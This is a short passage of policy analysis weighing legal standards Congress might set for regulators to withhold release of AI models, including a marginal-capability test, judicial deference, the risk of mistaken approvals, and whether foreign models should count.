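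Court review would constrain officials much less if the legal test were "unacceptable risk", because judges would probably defer to them on a phrase that vague. Congress could instead choose a test that lets officials hold back a model only if it can do something dangerous that models already available cannot. That test would not need rewriting each time capabilities improve, and a judge could examine the comparison in private.

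Requiring regulators to approve any model no more capable than those already available would have a serious drawback, since approving one dangerous model by mistake would clear the way for every later model of the same capability. Congress would also have to decide whether foreign models count. If they did, American officials could no longer hold back a domestic developer once a Chinese company had released an equally capable model for anyone to download.
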